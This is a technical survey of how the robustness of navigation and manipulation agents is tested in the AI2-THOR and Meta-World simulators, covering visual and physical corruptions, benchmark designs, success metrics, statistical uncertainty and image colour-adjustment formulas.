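# Robustness of navigation and manipulation agents to visual and physical changes in the AI2-THOR and Meta-World simulators

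## The two simulators, their tasks and what can be changed in them

AI2-THOR and Meta-World are simulators for training and testing embodied agents, which are programs that control a body, such as a wheeled robot or a robot arm, using data from its sensors. AI2-THOR simulates the rooms of a home, which an agent navigates using camera images. Meta-World simulates a robot arm working at a table. In both, researchers train a policy, the learned rule that maps the agent's observations to its next action.

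A policy that almost always succeeds under its training conditions may fail when the light is dimmer, the camera is lower or each step covers a different distance. A policy is robust to the extent that it still succeeds after such changes. Simulators are useful for studying robustness because an experimenter can change one property and keep everything else the same, which is hard to do with a real robot.

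### Navigation in AI2-THOR

Eric Kolve and colleagues presented the first of these simulators in *AI2-THOR* (2017). The simulator's first version has 120 near photo-realistic rooms, divided among kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms. Artists modelled them by hand from reference photographs to avoid the regularities found in automatically generated scenes. The rooms run in Unity, a game engine, and a Python interface lets a program move the agent, apply forces and handle objects. Researchers now call this set of rooms iTHOR.

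*RoboTHOR* (Deitke, Han and colleagues, 2020) later introduced a set of 89 whole apartments: 60 for training, 15 for validation and 14 for testing. The 14 test apartments also exist as physical rooms with movable walls and IKEA furniture, so a policy trained in the simulator can drive a real robot, the inexpensive LoCoBot, through the same layout. The simulated robot copies the LoCoBot's camera. Deitke and colleagues also measured by hand how far the real robot strayed from its commands and added similar noise to the simulated motion.

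An agent in these apartments picks one discrete action at a time from a short list. In *RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark built on the RoboTHOR apartments, the agent can move ahead by 0.25 m, turn left or right by 30°, or end the episode. When it has to look for objects, it can also tilt its view up or down by 30°. After every action it receives a new egocentric image (one from its own camera) of 224 × 224 pixels. During training, its movements are slightly noisy, with a standard deviation of 5 mm on a step and 0.5° on a turn.

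Most of the evidence comes from two navigation tasks. In point-goal navigation (PointNav), the agent starts at a random place and heading and must reach a point given by coordinates relative to its own position. A simulated GPS and compass track where it is. Chattopadhyay and colleagues count an episode as a success if the agent issues the end action within 0.2 m of the goal. In object-goal navigation (ObjectNav), the agent must instead find a given kind of object, such as a television, from a list of 12. It has no GPS or compass, and it succeeds if it issues the end action within 1.0 m of such an object while the object is in view. In both tasks, passing the goal without stopping counts as failure, as does exceeding 300 steps.

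ObjectNav is the much harder task because the agent has to search. In a test by Deitke and colleagues, people needed a median of 49.5 steps to find objects in the simulated apartments, where the shortest paths took 22. Success also requires the object to be in view, so narrowing the camera's view in a robustness test makes the success condition harder to meet, in addition to any effect on the policy.

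### Manipulation in Meta-World

*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) has 50 table-top tasks for a simulated Sawyer, a one-armed industrial robot, such as opening a drawer, hammering a nail and pushing a mug under a coffee machine. MuJoCo, a physics engine, computes the contacts and forces. Every task uses the same action, made up of four numbers between −1 and 1. Three change the hand's position along the x, y and z axes, and the fourth opens or closes the gripper (Farama Foundation, *Action Space*, official documentation).

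Yu and colleagues originally built Meta-World to test whether one policy can master many tasks and whether practice on some tasks speeds up the learning of others, rather than for robustness research. In MT10 and MT50, a policy is trained on 10 or 50 tasks and tested on the same tasks, while ML10 and ML45 hold back five tasks for testing, according to the Farama Foundation's *Benchmark Descriptions* page. Objects and goals change position in some of these sets, but the lighting, camera and gravity do not vary.

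In Meta-World's standard setup, the agent usually has no camera, so changing the lighting, colours or viewpoint would not affect its actions. It receives 39 numbers instead. The Farama Foundation's *State Space* page lists 18 of them, which give the position of the hand, the opening of the gripper, and the positions and orientations of up to two objects. According to EnvPool's *MetaWorld* page, which documents a faster reimplementation, the rest are the same 18 readings from the previous moment and three coordinates for the goal.

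Visual tests therefore need a camera. Yu and colleagues left image observations to future work, although their code could already render pictures. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Policy Adaptation with Contrastive Prompt Ensemble for Embodied Agents*, made the change for their own method, ConPE, which adds learned inputs to a pretrained image network. Their modified simulator, egocentric-Metaworld, gives the agent egocentric images as its observations. They use four tasks, each with a success threshold that Yu and colleagues set as a distance from the target:

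| Task | What the arm must do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Bring the hand to a goal position | Within 5 cm |
| Reach-wall | Do the same with a wall in the way | Within 5 cm |
| Button-press | Press a button, here from above | Within 2 cm |
| Door-open | Pull a hinged door open | Within 8 cm |

### What the agent observes and what its actions do

Researchers describe all these tasks with one piece of mathematics, the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has six parts:

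(S, A, P, R, Ω, O)

S is the set of states. A state is everything in the simulated world that affects what happens next, including where the furniture stands, where the agent is, which way it faces and how far its camera tilts. A is the set of actions. P is the transition function, which gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. R is the reward function, which assigns a number that is high when the agent does well. Ω is the set of observations the agent could receive, and O, the observation function, determines which of them it receives in a given state.

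"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means that the observation omits part of the state. For example, an image shows only one side of one room, so the television may be out of view behind the agent.

Choi and colleagues define the policy they are looking for, π\*, as the one that earns the most reward on average over many domains D:

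π\* = argmax over π of E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, π(oₜ)) ], with D drawn from p(D)

At each time t, the policy maps the observation oₜ to an action, and the reward depends on that action and the state sₜ. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, gives early rewards more weight than late ones. The average E is taken over both domains and chance events, so a policy that does well in one domain but fails in the others gets a low score.

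A domain is one complete setting of everything the experimenter can vary, and each property that can vary, such as hue or step size, is a domain factor. These factors fall into two groups, according to which part of the POMDP they change. Some change the observation function, so the agent receives a different image of a world that behaves as before. Others change the transition function, so an action leads to a different state, although each state looks the same as before. Chattopadhyay and colleagues follow this division, calling damage to the colour image "visual corruptions" and changes in movement "dynamics corruptions".

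| Setting | Changes to the observation function | Changes to the transition function |
|---|---|---|
| iTHOR rooms | Brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, field of view | Step size, turning angle, angle of each look up or down |
| RoboTHOR apartments | Low light, blur, noise, dirt on the lens, a cracked lens, narrower field of view | Biased or irregular steps and turns, sideways drift, a failed turning action |
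| Meta-World with a camera | Brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, camera position | Wind, gravity |

The right-hand column shows the difference between the simulators. Each navigation action in AI2-THOR has a set length or angle, which is the natural thing to alter. Meta-World simulates the forces on its arm, so an experimenter can add wind or strengthen gravity.

Choi and colleagues divide the changes differently. They formally define a domain by Ω and O alone, so domains differ only in what the agent observes, yet their experiments also vary step size, turning angle, wind and gravity. Step size is a property of P, because it changes where the agent ends up but not the image from any particular spot. It does change the sequence of images the agent receives as it crosses a room, which may be why they group it with visual changes. The distinction matters because changes to observations and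 changes to P leave different evidence.

Suppose an agent stands in front of a kitchen counter. If the experimenter shifts the hue, the shift appears in every pixel of the next image, and a policy, or an image network that feeds it, could in principle recognise the odd colours and correct for them immediately. If the experimenter instead leaves the colours alone and shortens the step from 25 cm to 1 cm, the image of the counter is identical to the one from training. The policy can detect the shorter step only after the agent has moved, because it needs the earlier image, the action and the later image together to tell that the counter has grown less in the picture than it should.

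A single picture may show the effects of wind or gravity, such as an object that has slid across the table or a hand that hangs below its commanded position. But the same picture could have other causes. For example, the object could have started there.

Some agents can compare one moment with the next. Those of Chattopadhyay and colleagues include a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step. Meta-World's 39 numbers include the previous reading, so a policy could work out how far the hand has just moved, though the vector does not record the action that moved it. But agents may not use this ability. If every step in training covers 25 cm, no reward depends on checking a step's length, so training is unlikely to produce a policy that checks it.

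### Measuring success

The success rate (SR) is the percentage of episodes in which the agent completes the task. It is the only score that the Meta-World tests need. Navigation studies usually add success weighted by path length (SPL), which gives less credit for detours. For one episode,

SPL = I × l / max(l, p)

where I is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, l is the length of the shortest path from start to goal and p is the length of the path the agent took. An agent that reaches its goal by a 5 m route where 4 m would have done scores 4/5, or 0.8. An agent that takes the perfect 4 m route and then fails to stop scores 0. Researchers average the score over all episodes and often multiply by 100.

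Together, SR and SPL distinguish failed episodes from successful ones with unnecessarily long routes. Under normal conditions, with a colour camera and no depth sensor, the PointNav agent of Chattopadhyay and colleagues had an SR of 98.8% and an SPL of 83.1, so its successful episodes averaged about 0.84. Their ObjectNav agent had an SR of 31.1% and an SPL of 14.3. Its successful episodes averaged about 0.46, which reflects the extra distance travelled while searching for the object. The low SR also limits what a robustness test can show for ObjectNav, because the agent already fails in over two thirds of episodes and its SR has little room to fall.

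SPL takes account of the distance travelled but not the number of actions, so it isn't lowered by turning on the spot or by covering the same distance in tiny steps. This matters when the step size changes. Choi and colleagues recorded demonstrations by an expert program in AI2-THOR under various settings. With ordinary 25 cm steps, the expert needed about 9.6 actions per episode and had an SPL of 0.90. With 1 cm steps, it needed 110 actions and its SPL rose to 0.97, although a robot with a limited battery or a limit of 100 actions would have done much worse with the smaller steps.

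### How the policies are trained

Most navigation policies come from reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, collects rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought more of them. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use this reward at each step:

rₜ = 10 × I − Δₜ − 0.01

The agent gets 10 points for finishing successfully. Δₜ is the change in its walking distance to the target, so getting closer earns points, and the last term deducts a little for every action. A full step straight towards the target earns 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24 points, a full step directly away loses 0.26, and a turn on the spot loses 0.01. The training algorithm is a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that runs across many processors. PPO keeps each update of the policy small. Training used about 75 million images in PointNav and 300 million in ObjectNav.

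An alternative is to imitate an expert. Choi and colleagues use PPO in AI2-THOR, but in Meta-World they use an imitation method called DAgger, with hand-written programs as the experts. The policy acts, the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the policy reached, and training continues on the growing collection of examples. These examples include situations that follow from the policy's own mistakes, which a flawless demonstration would not contain.

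An agent needs a great deal of experience to learn to interpret images and to act at the same time. Many researchers therefore start with an encoder already trained on other images. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, and it is called frozen if its weights stay fixed while the policy learns. The RoboTHOR baseline used a frozen ResNet-18, an older image network, with a small trainable network on top. Choi and colleagues use CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match photographs with their captions. CLIP's training images vary far more in lighting, colour and viewpoint than images from a few simulated rooms, so one might hope that its output changes little when a simulated room gets darker.

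This hope is only partly justified. Choi and colleagues tested EmbCLIP, an existing agent with a frozen CLIP encoder, on ObjectNav in AI2-THOR. It succeeded in 89.3% of episodes in the domains where its policy had trained and 59.0% in new domains. The new domains mixed visual and physical changes, so the drop cannot be attributed to the encoder's handling of images alone. An encoder that processes one image at a time also cannot detect a shorter step, because it produces the same output whenever it receives the same image. CLIP can therefore help with changes in the transition function only indirectly, by giving the policy better information for judging where the agent is.

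### Versions of Meta-World

Meta-World results from different studies may also not be comparable. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark's reward functions changed at some point without documentation. In the task of picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, the original rewards (V1) rise to about 1,200 on success, while their replacements (V2) reach at most 10. Researchers kept comparing new results under one set with published figures obtained under the other.

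The effect can be large enough to eliminate one method's lead over another. In a 2024 comparison by Hendawy and colleagues, their own method, MOORE, had a success rate of 88.7% on the ten tasks of MT10, against 71.8% for an older method, Soft Modularization. When McLean and colleagues ran both with the V2 rewards, MOORE reached 83.2% and Soft Modularization 84.9%. A third method, PaCo, went from 26.2% with V1 to 73.6% with V2. The current release lets users choose either set of rewards. Its task names end in "v3", as in reach-v3, but there is no third set.

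These figures come from reinforcement learning on numerical state. Choi and colleagues trained their Meta-World policies by imitation, which does not use the reward, so this fault should not affect them directly. But descriptions of the benchmark differ in more than the rewards. ML1, the simplest test of adaptation to new goals, uses 50 held-out positions according to Yu and colleagues and 10 according to the official documentation. A difference of a few points between two Meta-World studies is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version each used. This problem does not affect a drop measured within one study using the same code before and after the change.

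## How the tests choose training and test conditions

When a policy succeeds less often after a change, the cause might be the new colours, several changes acting together, or a room the agent has never entered. The choice of training and test conditions determines which of these causes a test can distinguish. Studies in AI2-THOR and Meta-World have used three main designs.

### One corruption at a time, in new apartments

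Chattopadhyay and colleagues train their agents in the 60 RoboTHOR training apartments, with clean camera images and only the simulated robot's slight movement noise. They test the agents in the 15 validation apartments, which the agents have never entered, first without corruption and then with one corruption at a time. Each test has 1,100 episodes in PointNav and 1,095 in ObjectNav. They sort the episodes into easy, medium and hard by the length of the shortest path, which is 4.40 to 9.61 m for hard PointNav episodes.

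Four of the seven visual corruptions come from an earlier collection of distortions for testing image classifiers: spatter (dirt or droplets on the lens), motion blur, defocus blur and speckle noise. Chattopadhyay and colleagues added low light, a cracked lens and a field of view cut from 79° to 39.5°. All except the cracked lens and the narrower field of view have five levels of severity, and the main results use the most severe level. Fixed random seeds determine the crack in each apartment, so every agent faces the same cracks.

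The four dynamics corruptions change what a movement command does:

- **Constant motion bias** makes every step in an episode 5, 10 or 15 cm too long or too short, or every turn 5°, 10° or 15° too large or too small.
- **Stochastic motion bias** draws each movement afresh. Steps average 25 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and turns average 30° with a standard deviation of 10°.
- **Motion drift** makes forward steps veer 10° to one side, which puts the agent up to 4.3 cm off its line with each step.
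- **Motor failure** disables either the left turn or the right turn for the whole episode.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also test six pairs, combining defocus blur, speckle noise or spatter with either stochastic motion bias or drift.

The basic test is zero-shot, but the benchmark also lets an agent adapt before it is scored. The agent may take up to about 166,000 steps in the corrupted test environment, without rewards or other feedback on its performance. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this the calibration budget and compare it to a newly delivered robot getting used to its surroundings. The budget equals about 550 maximum-length episodes, or 0.2% of the experience used to train the PointNav agent.

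They chose the number of steps allowed for adaptation by giving agents full rewards in the most severely corrupted environments and counting the steps they needed to recover reasonably well. The allowance is therefore large enough for an agent that receives rewards, but how much an agent can recover without them is an open question. An adapted agent has also had time to learn the test apartments, so part of its advantage over a zero-shot agent could come from knowing the rooms. A fairer comparison is with another agent that adapted in the same apartments.

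### Random combinations in a single room

Choi and colleagues change all the factors together. Their procedure for ConPE has four steps:

1. They draw a value for every domain factor at random and repeat this until they have 75 domains in AI2-THOR and 70 in Meta-World. All values within a factor's range are equally likely. Brightness can take any value from 0 to 1, while the turning angle takes one of a few fixed values.
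2. A hand-written expert performs the task in some of these domains, for ten episodes per domain factor. The recorded images train the visual representation.
3. The policy trains in 4 source domains.
4. They test the policy, without further training, in 30 seen target domains and 10 unseen ones.

A target domain is called "seen" if the part of the system that prepares the policy's images has learned from pictures taken there, although the policy itself has never acted there. Neither part has trained on an unseen target domain.

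Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Adaptive Cross-Embodiment Visuomotor Policy with Contrastive Prompt Orchestration*, use the same 4/30/10 split to test CAPO, a later method of the same kind. They test only ObjectNav, allow 500 steps per episode, and use 1,468 expert demonstrations that they collected themselves.

Both studies use just one of AI2-THOR's 120 rooms, a kitchen called FloorPlan21. Zhang and colleagues state that they train and evaluate there and that the sets differ only in their combination of domain factors. An "unseen" domain is therefore the same kitchen with, for example, dimmer light, a narrower view and smaller turns. A policy that has learned where the bowl usually stands could find it again even if it couldn't search an unfamiliar kitchen. The scores don't measure performance in new rooms, and they aren't comparable with ObjectNav scores from unfamiliar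 apartments.

Seen and unseen scores can differ even when the representation was trained on neither set of domains, so the difference between them can't be read as the effect of that training. EmbCLIP uses an unmodified CLIP encoder that never trains on the seen domains, so both sets of target domains are equally new to the encoder. Yet in ObjectNav, EmbCLIP succeeded in 77.6% of episodes in the seen domains and 59.0% in the unseen ones. Zhang and colleagues found almost the same drop, from 77.7% to 59.8%, for their own agent with a frozen CLIP encoder.

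The unseen AI2-THOR domains therefore seem to be harder in themselves, perhaps because they contain more extreme settings. In Meta-World's reach task, however, EmbCLIP did about equally well in both sets, with 64.7% and 66.7%. It is more useful to compare methods within one set of domains, but in the seen domains this comparison favours ConPE and CAPO, because their representations were trained on those domains and EmbCLIP's was not.

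### Many training environments, one new value

Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, extended Meta-World into a benchmark called Factor World. It has 19 tasks and 11 factors:

- lighting
- the texture, size, shape and starting position of objects
- the textures of the table and the background
- the positions of the camera and the table
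- the starting pose of the arm
- distractors, which are objects irrelevant to the task

Their own experiments use three of the tasks (moving a block to a goal, moving a block between bins, and opening a door) and measure the effect of seven of the factors. They leave out object size and shape because it is hard to write an expert program that can handle any object. They also leave out the arm's starting pose because a robot's operator can usually fix it. The object's starting position varies in every episode because people can rarely put a real object back in exactly the same place.

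A training environment in this design is one set of values for the factors. Xie and colleagues train policies on 5, 20, 50 or 100 such environments by behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to copy the actions in an expert's recordings. The total number of recordings stays the same, at 2,000 for the first task and 1,000 for each of the others. The first task therefore has 400 recordings per environment with 5 environments, and 20 with 100. Because the total is fixed, any improvement with more environments is due to variety.

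To test one factor F, they keep the other settings from training and sample 100 new values of F. The generalisation gap is

gap(F) = P_T − P_F

where P_T is the success rate in the training environments and P_F is the success rate after the change. A policy that succeeds in 90% of its training environments and 60% of those with new table textures has a gap of 0.30 for table texture.

The gap is the difference between P_T and P_F, so it can shrink without any gain in robustness. If P_T fell from 90% to 80% and P_F stayed at 60%, the gap would narrow from 0.30 to 0.20 even though the policy had only got worse. This could happen in practice, since Xie and colleagues found that success in the training environments fell slightly as they added more of them. A narrower gap indicates greater robustness only if P_F has also risen.

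The gaps for different factors also reflect different kinds of novelty. Xie and colleagues train with 81 textures and test with 81 others, and they train with 100 distractor objects and test with 70 others. In the main comparison, they draw both training and test camera positions from the same range, 2.5 cm either side of the usual position. They also try ranges of 5 and 7.5 cm, but widen them for training and testing together. The policy is therefore tested on new textures, but on new camera positions only within the range used in training. Any ranking of the factors by difficulty depends partly on how wide the experimenter made each range.

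For two factors changed together, they use another measure:

(P_AB − min(P_A, P_B)) / min(P_A, P_B)

P_A and P_B are the success rates with one factor changed, and P_AB is the rate with both changed. Suppose a policy that never fails in training succeeds in 60% of episodes with new table textures and 80% with new lighting. If it still succeeds in 60% with both changes, the measure is 0, because adding the new lighting to the new textures did not lower the success rate further. If the two changes caused failures independently, the expected success rate would be 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, and the measure would be −20%. A result near zero therefore means that the two changes mostly cause failures in the same episodes.

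### What each design can separate

The designs answer different questions, as this comparison shows:

| Effect of interest | Chattopadhyay and colleagues | Choi and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | Measured against the clean score in the same apartments | Not separable in the main tests | Measured as a generalisation gap |
| A combination | Six pairs of a visual and a dynamics corruption | Measured for all factors together | All 21 pairs of the seven factors |
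| A value outside the training range | Tested, with up to five severities | Mixed with values inside the range | New textures and objects, but positions from the training range |
| A new room | Present in every test, but not measured separately | Not tested | Not tested |

The single-corruption test identifies causes most clearly. The clean and corrupted episodes take place in the same 15 apartments, so the new rooms cannot explain the difference in results. Measuring the effect of the new rooms would require comparing clean episodes in the training apartments with clean episodes in the new ones. For PointNav this effect must be small, because the agent succeeds in almost every clean episode in the new apartments. But in real deployments, conditions rarely change one at a time, and six pairs are a small sample of the possible combinations.

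Random combinations of settings are closer to deployment, where a different robot may have another camera and step length and work under different lighting, but they make it impossible to tell which setting caused a failure. An AI2-THOR domain has at least eight settings, four for colour and light and four for the camera and movements. Ten test results are barely enough to estimate eight separate effects, even if the effects add up. The four source domains are also limited, since they contain at most four values of each setting. If the darkest domain also has the narrowest view, the policy is never trained on darkness with a wide view.

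Choi and colleagues partly make up for this with a supplementary test that varies one factor at a time. It covers ten factors, labelled DF0 to DF9, but the accompanying explanation identifies only DF0, the camera position. The test can show that a method is weaker on some factors than on others. Without the other nine names, though, it is of limited use for deciding which property of a robot to keep constant.

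Drawing values at random also mixes tests of interpolation with tests of extrapolation. Suppose the source domains have brightness values of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A test domain at 0.6 falls between two training values, while one at 0.05 is nearly dark and falls well below all of them. Both count as unseen, and the average success rate combines their results. To separate them, an experimenter would have to reserve part of the range for testing, for example by training only above 0.3 and testing below it.

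### Whether the task is still possible

A fall in success is evidence of a fragile policy only if some other policy could have succeeded. For example, if the camera lens is completely covered, failing to find the television doesn't show that the policy is fragile. Experimenters therefore need to estimate what success rate is achievable after the change.

To check whether the PointNav task can still be completed under a visual corruption, Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained the agent further under that corruption, with full rewards, for 166,000 steps. With the worst spatter, its success rose from 33.6% to 91.8%, close to its rate without corruption, so most of the episodes lost to spatter could be completed. Success reached 97.2% with defocus blur and 96.5% with a cracked lens. With the narrower field of view, it rose from 42.5% to only 72.9%, which could mean that the narrow view leaves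 out necessary information or that the agent needed more training. The check covers only these four visual corruptions, and only in PointNav.

A rough calculation suggests that PointNav remains solvable under the dynamics corruptions. The shortest step under constant motion bias is 10 cm, so the longest PointNav route takes about 97 forward steps, well within the limit of 300. With the longest step, 40 cm, an agent walking straight at the goal can always stop within 20 cm of it, though in the worst case it stops exactly at the edge of the success zone.

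Motor failure also leaves the task possible in principle. An agent that cannot turn left by 30° can turn right eleven times to face the same way. But each such turn takes ten extra actions, so a route with many left turns could exceed the action limit. A low score under motor failure therefore reflects both the policy's failure to find this workaround and the extra actions the workaround requires.

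Choi and colleagues address feasibility before the test by choosing turning angles with which the task can still succeed. Their expert also completed the kitchen task with 1 cm steps, but steps that small would make many of the apartment episodes impossible, because 300 of them cover only 3 m. Whether a setting is fair therefore depends as much on room size and the action limit as on the setting itself.

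*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tests manipulation in another simulator, CoppeliaSim. It applies 14 kinds of change to 20 robot-arm tasks from the RLBench benchmark. The changes include object friction, mass and size, colours, lighting and camera position. Policies train only on unchanged scenes, as in the apartment tests. Pumacay and colleagues chose tasks that their scripted expert could still carry out after the changes, which rules out cases where no solution exists.

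With all the changes applied together, one policy, PerAct, had a success rate 28.1 percentage points lower than in unchanged scenes. Training PerAct with all the changes present recovered 21.1 of those points. The remaining 7 points suggest that the changed scenes are somewhat harder even for a policy trained in them, so the 28.1-point drop slightly overstates how fragile the policy was.

### How much ten domains and three seeds can establish

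Every result from these designs is an average over a sample, which is sometimes small. Choi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues each repeat their experiments with three random seeds. A seed fixes the random numbers used in a run, such as the network's starting weights, so repeating training with different seeds shows how much chance in training affects the result.

Three repetitions give only a rough estimate of an agent's score. EmbCLIP scores 59.0% on ObjectNav in the unseen domains, with a spread of 6.4 points. If this is the standard deviation over three seeds, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 75%. A 20-point lead over such a score is encouraging, but its exact size is uncertain, and a 5-point lead could easily disappear if the test were repeated.

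The choice of domains also adds uncertainty that the spread between seeds doesn't include unless each seed comes with newly drawn domains. Suppose a method's success rate varies between domains with a standard deviation of 20 points, which is plausible when some domains are nearly dark and others are normally lit. The average over ten domains would then be uncertain by about 14 points in either direction, and the average over 40 domains by about 6 points.

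Choi and colleagues use 40 target domains in a separate experiment that starts from pretrained policies. They also call these domains unseen, but say only that they were not used to train the policy, so some may have been used to train the visual representation.

Comparisons between methods are safer than the scores themselves, because all the methods face the same domains and a nearly dark domain lowers every score. The best evidence would be results for each domain, since an average over the ten unseen domains does not show how many of them each method won. Chance would be a very poor explanation if one method beat another in all ten, but still a reasonable one if it won eight and lost two, because two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time.

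Xie and colleagues repeat their tests the most, with five seeds for each task and 100 new values for each factor, but they cover only three tasks. Chattopadhyay and colleagues run over 1,000 episodes per test, which reduces the random error from the episodes alone to about 1.5 percentage points. But these episodes take place in only 15 apartments, and their main results don't report the spread across repeated training runs. Pumacay and colleagues use one training seed and 25 episodes per test. At a 50% success rate, 25 episodes give a standard error of 10 percentage points for a single task, so only their averages over many tasks are informative.

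### Whether policies may train on the test corruptions

An agent can do well on a test of blurred images by training on blurred images. Deliberately altering training images, known as augmentation, is a standard and often sensible technique, but it changes what the test measures. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore recommend that later users of their benchmark keep its corruptions out of training. A good score would then show that the policy can handle a type of corruption it did not see in training.

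The rule is hard to apply when a training augmentation resembles a test corruption. Chattopadhyay and colleagues try augmentation with random crops, random shifts and altered colours, none of which is on their list of corruptions. But cropping an image looks much like narrowing the camera's field of view, and they use a tight crop to imitate the narrower view when they test an ordinary image classifier. The augmentation helped most with the narrower field of view, as this similarity would suggest. That gain is therefore weaker evidence of robustness to unfamiliar corruptions than a similar gain with spatter would have been.

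*NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026), a navigation benchmark, tests seven agents in the simulator Habitat, using digital copies of real buildings. It applies eight corruptions to the colour image, four to the depth sensor and five to written instructions, but leaves changes in movement to future work. Its main score is the share of an agent's performance on uncorrupted inputs that remains under corruption, averaged over the corruptions.

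Agents can rank differently by this share than by the drop in percentage points. An agent that falls from 90% to 60% success loses 30 points and keeps two thirds of its success, while one that falls from 30% to 10% loses 20 points and keeps one third. The share is fairer when agents start from very different levels, but it becomes unstable when the clean score is close to zero.

Jiang and colleagues train one of the agents, ETPNav, on the benchmark's own types of corruption. When each training episode had a single corruption throughout, the agent kept an average of 92% of its success rate without corruption across the eight image corruptions. In another version, they gave extra training on the corruptions that had proved hardest in an earlier evaluation. These results are useful for preparing a robot for an expected fault, such as a dirty camera, but they do not show how the agent would cope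 with an unanticipated one.

Xie and colleagues and Choi and colleagues use designs that fall between these two approaches. Both vary the lighting during training, then test the policy on lighting values or combinations that were not used in training. A good score shows that the policy can handle new amounts of a kind of change it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a corresponding limit for CAPO. They say its ability to adapt depends on how diverse the source domains are, and that it may do worse under extreme changes unlike any it has learned to represent.

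## Changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue

The simplest way to change what an agent observes is to alter the colours of its images. The standard operations change brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The machine-learning library PyTorch combines all four in a function called ColorJitter, which researchers often apply to training images to add variety.

### What each operation does to a pixel

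A digital image stores three numbers for each pixel: the amounts of red, green and blue. On a scale from 0 to 1, a brown table top might be (0.6, 0.4, 0.2). Three of the four operations mix the image with a plainer reference image:

new value = f × old value + (1 − f) × reference value

The factor f sets the strength of the change. At f = 1 the image stays the same, at f = 0 only the reference is left, and above 1 the image moves further away from the reference. For brightness the reference is black, which is 0, so the formula multiplies every value by f. For contrast the reference is the mean grey level of the whole image. For saturation it is a greyscale copy of the image, as in PyTorch's source code.

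To change the hue, the program converts each pixel to HSV, which describes a colour by its hue (a position on the colour wheel), its saturation and its value (the largest of its red, green and blue amounts). It then rotates the hue by a fraction of a full circle and converts the pixel back. A shift of 0.5, or half a circle, gives the complementary colour.

Here is what each operation does to the brown pixel, in an image whose mean grey level is 0.45:

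| Operation | Factor | Result | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1.5 | (0.90, 0.60, 0.30) | Light brown |
| Contrast | 3.3 | (0.95, 0.29, 0) | Vivid orange-red |
| Saturation | 1.7 | (0.71, 0.37, 0.03) | Strong orange-brown |
| Hue | 0.4 | (0.20, 0.60, 0.56) | Turquoise |

Changing the contrast can destroy information. Red becomes 3.3 × 0.6 − 2.3 × 0.45, or about 0.95, and green becomes about 0.29. Blue becomes −0.375, which an image cannot store, so the program replaces it with 0, a step called clipping.

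At this setting, every value below about 0.31 becomes 0 and every value above about 0.62 becomes 1. If a dark cupboard and its slightly darker handle are both below 0.31 in all three colour channels, both turn pure black, and no encoder can recover the handle from that image.

A hue shift loses almost no information, since shifting the hue back restores the original image. Darkening is reversible in theory but less so in practice, because most images store only 256 levels per colour channel. At a brightness of 0.05, about 13 of those levels remain, and at 0 the whole image is black.

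### The values in ConPE's domains

Choi and colleagues list example domains for both simulators. An ordinary image has a brightness, contrast and saturation of 1.0 and a hue of 0, which fits the formulas above. The altered examples use a contrast of 3.3, a saturation of 1.7 and a hue of 0.4 in both simulators, and a brightness of 1.5 in Meta-World. In AI2-THOR, brightness ranges from 0 to 1, so the kitchen can only get darker, and about one domain in ten has less than a tenth of the normal brightness.

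However, Choi and colleagues do not state their formulas in the paper, and the neutral values alone do not determine them. *Adjustment*, from the documentation of Kornia, another image library, lists two definitions each for brightness, contrast and saturation. One definition of brightness adds the factor instead of multiplying by it. Its neutral value would be 0, so ConPE's neutral value of 1.0 rules it out.

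The contrast formula is harder to determine, because Kornia's simpler version has the same neutral value of 1.0 as the usual one. The simpler version multiplies each value by the factor without using the mean. At 3.3, it would turn the brown pixel into (1, 1, 0.66), a pale yellow, while the usual formula gives orange-red. The unit of hue also matters, because 0.4 of a full circle is 144°, but 0.4 radians is only 23°. Anyone reproducing these domains would need the formulas from the code that made the images.

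The expert demonstrations confirm that the colour changes do not alter the task itself. In AI2-THOR, the expert's average episode was almost exactly as long with altered contrast, saturation or hue as in the ordinary domain. In Meta-World, the listed demonstrations with each of the four colour changes took 48 steps, as did an example with ordinary colours. A policy that fails in these domains therefore fails because of its images. However, the main scores don't isolate the effect of colour.

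### Editing the picture or changing the lamps

"Low light" in a simulator can mean either that the experimenter darkened the rendered image or that they dimmed the lamps in the room and re-rendered the scene.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues edit the finished picture by converting it to HSV and altering the value channel. If they scale that channel, this is the same as multiplying red, green and blue by one number, so halving the value turns the brown pixel into (0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Choi and colleagues probably edit the picture as well, since they describe illumination as a pixel-level factor and contrast is a property of a picture rather than of a light source.

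AI2-THOR can also change the lamps with the function RandomizeLighting, announced in April 2021. The example on the simulator's *Domain Randomization* page multiplies the strength of the lamps by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5 and gives their light a random colour. A setting called "synchronized" determines whether the lamps all change together or separately. A companion function announced in May 2021, RandomizeMaterials, gives objects new surfaces. An experimenter can restrict the choice to materials from certain types of room, and the simulator has separate materials for test scenes, so a policy can be tested on surfaces that never appeared in its training.

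Dimming one lamp darkens some parts of an image more than others. The area near a window stays bright, a shadow may weaken or move, and a reflection on the worktop may vanish. An encoder could correct a uniformly dark image by rescaling every pixel by the same factor, but this would not correct the uneven changes caused by dimming one lamp.

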